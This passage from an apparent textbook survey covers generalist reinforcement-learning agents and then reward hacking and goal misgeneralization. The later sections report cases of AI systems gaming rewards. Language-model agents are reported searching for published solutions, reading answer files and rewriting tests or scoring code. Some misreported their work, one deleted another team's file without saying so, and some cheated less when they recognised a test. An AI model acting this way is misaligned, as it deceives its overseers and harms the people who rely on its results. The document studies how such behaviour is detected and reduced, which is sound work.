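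Newt may not need its planner. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained MR.Q, which learns to predict but never plans, on the same 200 tasks. It scored 0.11 after 2 million steps, compared with Newt's 0.08, and the two finished with similar scores. In tests on four of the ten domains, even ordinary TD3, with no predictive training, matched or beat Newt. These runs lasted only 10 million steps, so planning may still help in longer runs.

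Predictive training seemed to increase the shared network's capacity to represent the tasks. In MR.Q, it took 89 independent directions to describe 95% of the variation in features across one group of movement tasks, compared with 21 without predictive training.

### Copying specialists

A designer can also train a separate specialist for each task and then train one network to copy them all, which is called distillation. Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, did this for a robot hand that had to grasp ten objects, such as a mug and a power drill, lift them by 20 cm and hold them for three seconds:

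1. PPO trains one specialist per object in simulation. The specialist receives a recorded human hand movement and learns corrections to it. It also knows the object's exact position, mass and friction.
2. The specialists supply 1,000 successful attempts per object. An attempt goes into the collection only if the specialist also succeeds in five further trials from varied starting positions.
3. One network learns to imitate all 10,000 attempts, using only what a real robot could sense: a depth camera's view, its own joint positions, and whether each of four fingertips is touching something.

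The distilled network succeeded in 68.3% of simulated trials. A network trained on all ten objects by reinforcement learning, with as many updates as the ten specialists combined, reached 56.0%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 56.0% was measured at the end of training and the 68.3% in a separate final test. However, the jointly trained network did worse despite having the exact object data and the human movements.

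The specialists averaged 94.3%, 26 points above the distilled network. The gap was 4 points for a bottle of bleach and 47 for the mug. Some of the gap may come from information the distilled network lacked, but missing position data alone probably doesn't explain it, because a version that received each object's identity and exact position instead of a camera view scored only 58.4%. On a real robot, the distilled network succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with five new objects, though it only had to transfer one skill, grasping and lifting.

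Gato applied imitation to far more varied tasks. DeepMind converted images, text, joystick moves and robot movements into sequences of numbered units called tokens, and trained a network with about 1.2 billion weights to predict the next token. On a scale where random play scores zero, Gato scored more than half as high as the expert it had learned from on 450 of 604 control tasks. When tasks look alike, users can show Gato which one to do by starting it with a short recording of that task.

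Gato itself never trained on rewards, although many of the experts it imitated were reinforcement learning agents. An agent that reaches half of an expert's score can still play quite poorly. Hansen and colleagues object that the method needs a huge number of expert recordings (over 63 million for Gato) and that the experts' ability limits what the network can achieve. JAT, an open-source agent from 2024 that covers 157 tasks, also learns by imitation. Its developers found that predicting observations as well as actions improved its performance, much as prediction helps MR.Q.

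### Scoring the same experience with several rewards

A network can get some of the benefit of training on many tasks without practising them. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) store the parts of each reward, such as speed and effort, and later recompute the reward with different weights. Suppose a simulated dog runs at speed 2 with effort 3, and its reward is the speed minus 0.1 times the effort, which is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. If speed counts half as much and effort four times as much, the same step earns 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2.

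The network receives a description of the reward along with the observation, so it can learn a different behaviour for each reward. About half of the training uses the original reward, and the agent always follows the original reward when it collects experience. If several tasks share the same body, the method can also train on the rewards from those other tasks. The agent then also learns something about walking and standing from an attempt to run.

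On four tasks with the simulated dog, borrowing rewards let the agent reach 80% of full performance after about 200,000 steps, 2.3 times as fast as ordinary joint training. An agent trained on a single task, using only reweighted versions of that task's reward, improved by about 10%. Removing the description of the reward made performance much worse, because the network then had to produce the same output for different rewards.

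Nauman and colleagues also used the dog tasks to separate two reasons why joint training helps. One agent learned a single task but trained on recordings from all four. Another learned from all four rewards but had recordings from only one task. Both beat ordinary single-task training, and full joint training, which used the recordings and rewards from all four tasks, did best. The comparison requires calculating one task's reward from another's recordings, which is easy for running and walking but meaningless for Pong and a robot arm.

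### Tasks the network has never trained on

In Green and colleagues' drone experiments, specialist policies trained on one track finished none of the unfamiliar tracks. They had effectively memorised a route, and could crash when the researchers added a gate along the path they were already flying. The policy trained on many tracks succeeded on 69.8% of attempts at new ones. It flew 14.5% slower than the specialists on their own tracks, and it completed all four of those tracks with a real drone. When the researchers placed the training gates at random instead of along a smooth curve, the combined score for success and speed halved.

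Earlier training may help an agent learn a new task even if it can't do the task immediately. On 20 tasks left out of its training, some with unfamiliar bodies, Newt scored 0.192 at first and 0.868 after 100,000 steps of practice on each. The same agent starting from random weights went from 0.013 to 0.480. Obando-Ceron and colleagues held out 28 tasks and gave each agent 200,000 steps of practice. MR.Q rose from 0.13 to 0.62 and Newt from 0.09 to 0.55. Newt's lower scores in this second test are compatible with the first results, because the tasks were different and Newt had trained for only 10 million steps beforehand.

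DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, varied the tasks much more. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and games, and expressed each goal as a combination of simple conditions, such as a black cube being near a purple sphere. The agent received this expression as its goal, and the program used it to calculate the reward, so nobody had to write a reward for each game. In the last stage of training, an agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Training favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.

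The final agents earned some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. That is a low standard, but the agents also showed useful general habits. When they didn't know how to reach a goal, they often moved objects around until the goal's conditions were met. With about 30 minutes of extra training, they learned some difficult new games that an agent starting from scratch couldn't learn.

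AdA, its 2023 successor, adapts to a new task without changing its weights. It gets several attempts at the same task and keeps the earlier ones in memory. The new version of XLand had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. Training rewarded the total over all attempts, so the agent could score higher by using the first attempt to find out what the objects did. On hand-designed tasks outside its training, AdA improved over a few minutes of play about as fast as people did. However, the controls, the physics and the way of stating goals were the same as in training.

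SIMA 2 had to play more unfamiliar games. Google DeepMind had to mix ordinary Gemini training data with the recordings of human play to preserve the abilities of the Gemini model inside the agent, and it used reinforcement learning only in the training games. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the training games and came close to human players, though it was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

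The team held out two games for testing, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where it used 50 tasks. Coinlive's *Google DeepMind Pushes Further Into Virtual Intelligence With SIMA 2* gives success rates on these games of 45% to 75% for SIMA 2 and 15% to 30% for SIMA 1. Those figures may be too high or cover easier tasks, because SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks in the team's separate self-improvement test in ASKA. The improvement over SIMA 1 is better established than the exact rates.

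ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar content than Minecraft because it only became available in June 2024. SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, but Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about it. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". Google DeepMind acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks and precise movements, and that its memory is short.

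### When practice with rewards carries over to new tasks

Robot developers now often start with a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model trained further on robot recordings to output movements. Such a model can attempt many tasks but often fails. Practice with rewards makes it more reliable at the task it practises. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains extend beyond that task.

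They used the model π0.5 in simulated homes, where it had to pick up various objects and initially succeeded about 30% of the time. It practised on between 1 and 144 tasks, over ten rounds of 20 attempts per task. The researchers compared three ways of learning from those attempts:

| Method | What it trains |
|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | The policy copies its own successful attempts |
| Best-of-N | A critic learns to estimate returns and picks the best of 32 actions that the unchanged policy suggests |
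| OGPO | A critic learns to estimate returns, and the policy trains to choose actions that the critic values highly |

After practice on a single task, the model often got worse at picking up other objects. With many varied tasks, the methods with a critic improved success by up to 58 percentage points when a familiar object appeared in a new scene, and by up to 39 points for new objects. Filtered imitation transferred much less. The gains seem to come from the critic, because Best-of-N improved success on new objects without changing the policy.

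Varied practice helped most when the tasks required different movements. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, while practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new scenes. Learning to pick up spatulas also seemed to help with forks and knives, which need a similar grasp. After practice on 144 tasks, OGPO succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the original model, while Best-of-N reached 44%. Changing the policy, as OGPO does, gave larger gains overall but could damage skills that the practice tasks didn't use.

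On LIBERO, a more varied set of simulated robot tasks, practice on many tasks reduced forgetting but didn't produce the same improvement on new ones. All the successful transfer was in simulation and involved picking things up. The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, because the critic learns little when every attempt fails.

### General agents in late 2026

Some of the best general agents for robots are now language models not designed specifically for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several on ten household and industrial tasks, with each model controlling a simulated humanoid. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in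 61 of 100 episodes. Like AdA, it adapted without changing its weights, but its memory was notes and programs that a person can read.

Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF tested models on a two-armed robot, using 16 tasks repeated 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt task had failed.

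Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot skills, ahead of every model built for robots. Across five benchmarks, the best system succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. But most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, and the robots are slow. A robot that reliably does half of such tasks can also have the same average success rate as one that does all of them half the time.

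### What comes from pretraining and what from reward

An agent built on a pretrained model can succeed at a new task because of what the model already knew, because of its practice with rewards, or both. The agents in this section differ a lot in this respect:

| Agent | From existing text, images or recordings | From reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gato | All its behaviour | Nothing directly, though rewards trained many of its experts |
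| Newt | Its starting policy and world model, from demonstrations | Improvement over 100 million steps of practice |
| AdA | Almost nothing | How to explore a new task and use what it finds |
| SIMA 2 | Language, general knowledge and basic play | Further practice on checkable tasks in the training games |
| π0.5 with OGPO | Following instructions and some ability to grasp | Up to 58 points more success in new scenes |

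AdA shows that rewards alone can teach an agent to adapt, but this required a purpose-built world with an enormous number of tasks. AdA also can't follow an ordinary sentence. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. When told to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. These abilities must come largely from Gemini, because the game training contained nothing that would teach them.

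Korniak and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what reward contributes, because they tested the same model before and after practice. With rewards, the model succeeded much more often at tasks it could already do some of the time, and the improvement extended to similar tasks. Dreamer 4 showed a similar pattern in Minecraft, where its policy first learned from human recordings and imagined practice then helped most with the hardest items.

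The humanoid result can't be divided up like this, because a test of finished models can show how well they control a humanoid but not which part of their training taught them to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's developers, like those of other current language models, combine pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks such as coding. The coding practice may well have helped the model write the programs that moved the robot, even if none of the rewards involved robots.

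## Detecting and correcting reward hacking

Nearly every result so far has been a score or a success rate. An agent can score well and still fail to do what its designers wanted, and in two well-known cases this was obvious on screen but not in the average score.

### Two agents that scored too well

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers included the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the game's own score as the reward. They wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It scored 20% more than human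 players on average, so anyone who saw only the scores, and not how it played, would have thought it was racing well. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, as the progress bonus did in the two-cell corridor.

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms, avoids enemies and moves on to the next level after landing on every platform. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks on the game's score with an evolution strategy, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. Each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each, and averaged the weights of the best 50. One of the resulting agents stopped working through the level and waited at the edge until an enemy came close, then jumped off. The enemy followed, and the points for killing it earned the agent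 a new life, so the agent could do it again. Another agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked, the next level never started, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers couldn't explain why the game did this.

The researchers noticed both behaviours by watching the agents play. The uneven scores were also a clue. The agent that exploited the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, and the training run with the highest average, 263,242, had a standard deviation of 433,050, consistent with a few enormous scores among many low ones. Whether exploiting the bug counts as reward hacking depends on the intended goal. It serves the goal of setting a record, but it makes the score useless as a measure of how well the agent plays Q*bert.

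### A definition, and why safe rewards are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the intended reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the specified one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

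An agent could earn more of the specified reward by switching to a policy that earns less of the intended one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Specified reward | Do the rewards rank any two policies in opposite orders? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
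| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

If three rooms have equal value, a reward function that leaves out the kitchen is harmless, but one that leaves out both the kitchen and the bedroom isn't. A reward function can also safely ignore small differences in value between the rooms, until one room is worth more than the other two together.

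Even the harmless cases are harmless only if the robot never acts at random. If the specified reward leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten has an intended return of 1.9 a day and a specified return of 0.9. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, gets 1 on both. The specified reward therefore favours the second robot, even though it does less of the intended cleaning.

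Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for doing so. By mixing policies, an agent can change these frequencies a little at a time, and if the two rewards weight them differently, some change will raise one return and lower the other. Restricting the agent to policies that already do well on the specified reward doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite list of policies, some safe pairs do exist.

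The definition is strict, because the rewards count as hackable if they disagree even slightly about which of two policies is better, even if training never produces either policy. Almost every reward that people write is hackable by this definition, so it doesn't help identify the ones that will cause trouble. A definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what designers worry about. It requires the specified reward to correlate with the intended one under a reference policy. The specified reward is then hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the intended reward than the reference policy. With ordinary human play as the reference, the CoastRunners score looks hackable, because people finish the race and the circling boat doesn't.

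### What happens as agents become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether better agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They used four environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, COVID restrictions in a simulated city, insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards, then trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

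| Kind of flaw | Example | Harmed the intended return | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims in the wrong balance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different quantity stands in for the aim | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Scope: the reward covers only part of the situation | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

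Nine cases are too few to show which kind of flaw is most dangerous. The researchers also chose the cases, so the failure rate of five in nine is a poor estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

The abrupt changes are more worrying. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging slows them all to 27 metres a second. If the joining car stops instead, the other 19 can travel at 30, and the average is 28.5. Stopping earns a higher reward, even though the people in the stationary car never reach their destination.

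In four of the nine cases, behaviour switched like this at some network size, and the intended return dropped sharply. Someone who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues also found drops in the intended return when they trained an agent for longer, gave it finer control or improved its observations. In most cases the intended and specified rewards were strongly correlated, so a high correlation isn't enough to make a reward safe. Designers need to check a reward again when they switch to a better algorithm, even if it worked with the previous one.

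More capability didn't always hurt. In Riverraid, where agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still while the game continued.

### Goodhart's law and when to stop training

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people start optimising it. In reinforcement learning, the intended return often rises and then falls during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this with geometry.

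A hypothetical cleaning robot has six hours a day to work. It needs two hours to clean the attic and one to clean the bedroom. The owner values each cleaning equally, but the specified reward counts only attic cleanings. At first the robot cleans the bedroom twice and wastes the other four hours.

| Stage of training | Attic cleanings | Bedroom cleanings | Specified return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
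| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No spare time left | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| End | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The robot can spend more time cleaning the attic without spending less on the bedroom until it runs out of spare time, after which each extra hour in the attic leaves one hour less for the bedroom.

On a graph with attic cleanings on one axis and bedroom cleanings on the other, the possible policies fill a shape with straight edges. Each reward is a direction on the graph. The specified reward points along the attic axis, and the intended reward points diagonally, at 45° to it. Training moves the policy in the specified direction until it reaches an edge, then along the edge. Moving along the edge still raises the specified return, but it can lower the intended one.

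The designer doesn't know the intended direction exactly but may be willing to assume that it lies within some angle θ of the specified one. If the specified reward is scaled to length 1, the rule is to stop training when

gain in specified return / distance moved on the graph < sin θ

In the example, the first stretch gains 2 over a distance of 2, a ratio of 1. The second gains 1 over a distance of √5, a ratio of about 0.45. For an angle θ of 45°, sin θ is about 0.71, which lies between the two ratios, so the rule stops training when the spare time runs out and the intended return is at its peak.

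If the assumption about the angle is right, the rule stops training before the intended return can fall, but it may stop too soon. If cleaning the bedroom were worth only 0.3, further training would raise the intended return from 2.6 to 3.0, and a designer who had assumed 45° would miss that gain.

Nobody can list how often a large network that learns from pixels visits every state, and the angle between its training reward and the intended reward is unknown. In practice, a designer can save copies of the agent throughout training and keep the one that does best on a separate measure of success.

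### How to check an agent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) built such a separate measure into its tests. Agents trained on a visible reward, while the researchers judged them with a performance function that the agents never received. In the environments that tested for badly specified rewards, A2C and Rainbow earned plenty of visible reward but performed poorly on the hidden measure. The same idea works for an ordinary project:

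1. Choose a second measure of success before training and keep it out of the reward. For CoastRunners it could be the share of races finished, and for Q*bert the number of levels completed.
2. Plot both measures throughout training. If the specified return rises while the second measure falls or stalls, look at what the agent is doing. Measure often, because the change can be abrupt.
3. Watch the highest-scoring episodes, because a hack often beats honest play. Watch some random ones too, since a hack with an ordinary score won't appear at the top.
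4. If there are too many tasks to watch, have a program check all of them for known tricks, then inspect the tasks where the two measures disagree most, along with a random sample of the rest.

Auditing agents' runs for cheating can change their measured success rate a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 language models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from files in the test system. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. A low cheating rate from a single audit may therefore reflect how the audit was done as much as how the agents behaved.

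Most developers can't inspect every run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or a language model as judge. This measures an agent's willingness to take an obvious shortcut, but it can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that audits the benchmark instead of the agent, and a checklist for benchmark designers based on eight kinds of flaw that had led to reward hacking before. Checking tasks in advance is worthwhile but not sufficient. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that rewrote the tests or the scoring code in tasks that METR had designed to resist cheating.

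An agent's account of its work is no substitute for checking the work itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) describes a grader flagging Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. Peralice at first suspected the grader was faulty because the model's explanation seemed honest, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

### How often current agents cheat

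The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a 2026 InternetUA news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

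| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than tampering with a score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. An average cheating rate doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A rate of 4% could mean that agents cheat rarely in every scenario or constantly in one scenario out of 25.

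Models' cheating rates differ enough to matter to anyone choosing one, but the exact rates depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's test, but peralice reports that on another set of scenarios, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

Models may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. In one environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls this work very tentative, as it took a few days and covered one environment. Still, if Fable 5.2 recognises some of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% may underestimate the rate in real work.

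### Repairing the task

Once designers know about a hack, they can usually prevent it by changing the reward or the environment. In CoastRunners they could reward finishing the race instead of hitting targets, and in Q*bert they could end the episode when the next level fails to start. Such a fix applies to every agent later trained in that environment, but it closes only the loophole that someone found. If designers leave a loophole open, training on the task can also lead to misconduct beyond it.

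Telling an agent not to cheat is easier but less reliable. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

When agents share a record of their work, correcting reward hacking has to include correcting that record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". On new problems with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen only an empty record.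 It therefore seems safer to delete a cheat from the record than to mark it as rejected.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers can't fix a loophole they haven't noticed. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes the agent cautious about situations its designers may not have considered. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted, given the environment they had in mind when they wrote it.

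Suppose designers write a reward for a delivery robot in a town with only roads and grass. They set road to 0 and grass to −1, and ice defaults to 0 because the town has none. The robot later reaches a frozen pond. Taken literally, the reward makes crossing the ice worth 0, which beats a detour worth −0.5. But any value for ice would have led to the same behaviour in the original town, so the 0 is no evidence of ice's true value. If the robot treats 1, 0 and −10 as equally likely values for ice, crossing is worth −3 on average, and the detour is better.

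Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward produced good behaviour in the environment it was written for. In CoastRunners it didn't, so the method would not have stopped the boat from circling. It is better suited to new situations. The evidence is also limited. According to Pan and colleagues, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced reward hacking caused by a wrong sensor reading in a 10-by-10 grid world. Working out how an agent would behave under many possible rewards would take far more computation for a large network.

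### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach keeps the agent near a policy that people already trust, such as one that imitates human players. For each action, training subtracts a penalty from the specified reward:

penalty = λ ln [ π(a) / π_trusted(a) ]

Here π(a) and π_trusted(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the trusted policy assign to action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent always takes the same action, the penalty is 0.69λ when the trusted policy takes that action half the time and 4.6λ when the trusted policy takes it 1% of the time. Dreamer 4 used this kind of penalty to keep its Minecraft play close to human play.

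A penalty for actions that people rarely take treats a brilliant move the same as an equally rare hack. It can also be too small to prevent a hack made up of common actions. Human players often turn the boat in CoastRunners, so no single turn would look unusual, even though no human would keep circling for the whole race. Comparing the places that the agent and human players visit would catch the loop more easily than comparing their actions.

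*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward repaired by its method does at least as well on the intended reward as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy does poorly.

### Confining what the agent learns from hacks

Penalties from imperfect monitors can fail, because an agent may learn to hack in ways that the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) present GRAFT, a method that freezes a language model's original weights and adds two sets of new neurons, called RETAIN and FORGET. The monitor determines which of the new neurons learn from an attempt, but never changes the reward.

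| Attempt | Update to RETAIN | Update to FORGET |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor finds no hack | Normal | Normal |
| Monitor finds a hack | None | Doubled |
| Practice on separate tasks without loopholes | Normal | None (switched off) |

After training, the developers delete FORGET. The practice without loopholes prepares the model to work without it.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only tests that always passed. During training with GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Once the researchers deleted FORGET, it almost never cheated in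 any of these ways. On a version of the puzzles without loopholes, it solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When the researchers instead updated both sets of neurons after every attempt and then deleted one, the cheating rate remained at roughly 22%, so confining the updates was essential.

This also prevented cheats the monitor couldn't detect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model already got its reward from the easy cheat during training, so it had less incentive to discover the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also reduced cheating in a model with 32 billion weights that they trained on a fixed set of recordings, where it had nothing to discover. When a prompt told it to cheat, the GRAFT version cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30%. They ran the training only once for each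 method.

GRAFT can reduce performance. Honest attempts also train FORGET, so deleting it may remove useful skills. If the model cheats in every attempt, it has no honest successes to learn from. In tests with a much smaller model, the researchers changed the practice with FORGET switched off so that it used the same hackable tasks and penalized detected hacks. Without this practice, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of six environments.

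In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) limit their claims to small models and simple monitors. In the reinforcement learning tests, these monitors followed fixed rules. A developer training a large agent would probably use a language model as the monitor, and its mistakes would be harder to predict. The researchers also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

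## Testing which goal the agent has learned

An agent can learn the wrong goal even after its designers repair the reward. This fault is called goal misgeneralization. The footballer that chased white boots was an invented example, but researchers have also produced the fault in trained agents, and their experiments show how to test for it.

### Why a correct reward can leave the goal open

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles such as lava and monsters. In the original game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the only reward is for collecting a coin, which always lies at the far right.

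Suppose the designer rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end instead. Because the coin is there in every training level, each attempt would earn the same reward as before. The learning algorithm uses only observations, actions and rewards, so with the same random seed it would produce the same network either way. The reward for the coin is correct, but it can't determine where the agent will go when the coin is somewhere else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Where the agent goes then depends on factors such as the network's architecture, the learning algorithm and chance.

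Testing on more levels of the same kind can't show which goal the agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if a policy can be the best possible for the rival goal and still fall short on the intended one. A CoinRun level is distinguishing if the coin is on a side platform, but not if it is at the end.

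### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

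When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and raising that share reduced the failures further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to get them anywhere.

It is less clear whether the original agents ignored the coin completely. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed, so the agent had probably been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, which suggests the coin had a small influence on their behavior.

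"Going to the end" could also mean either heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going.

| Possible goal | If the coin is elsewhere | If the agent can pass through the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Has no reason to go through |
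| Reach the end wall | Passes the coin | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Passes the coin | Goes through and continues |
| What the agents did | Usually passed the coin | Went through and continued every time |

### Collecting keys and following a partner

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest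 that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent found keys more often than it earned rewards.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each episode, earning a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner, a simple program that knew the order, and learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

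### A wrong goal or a lost skill

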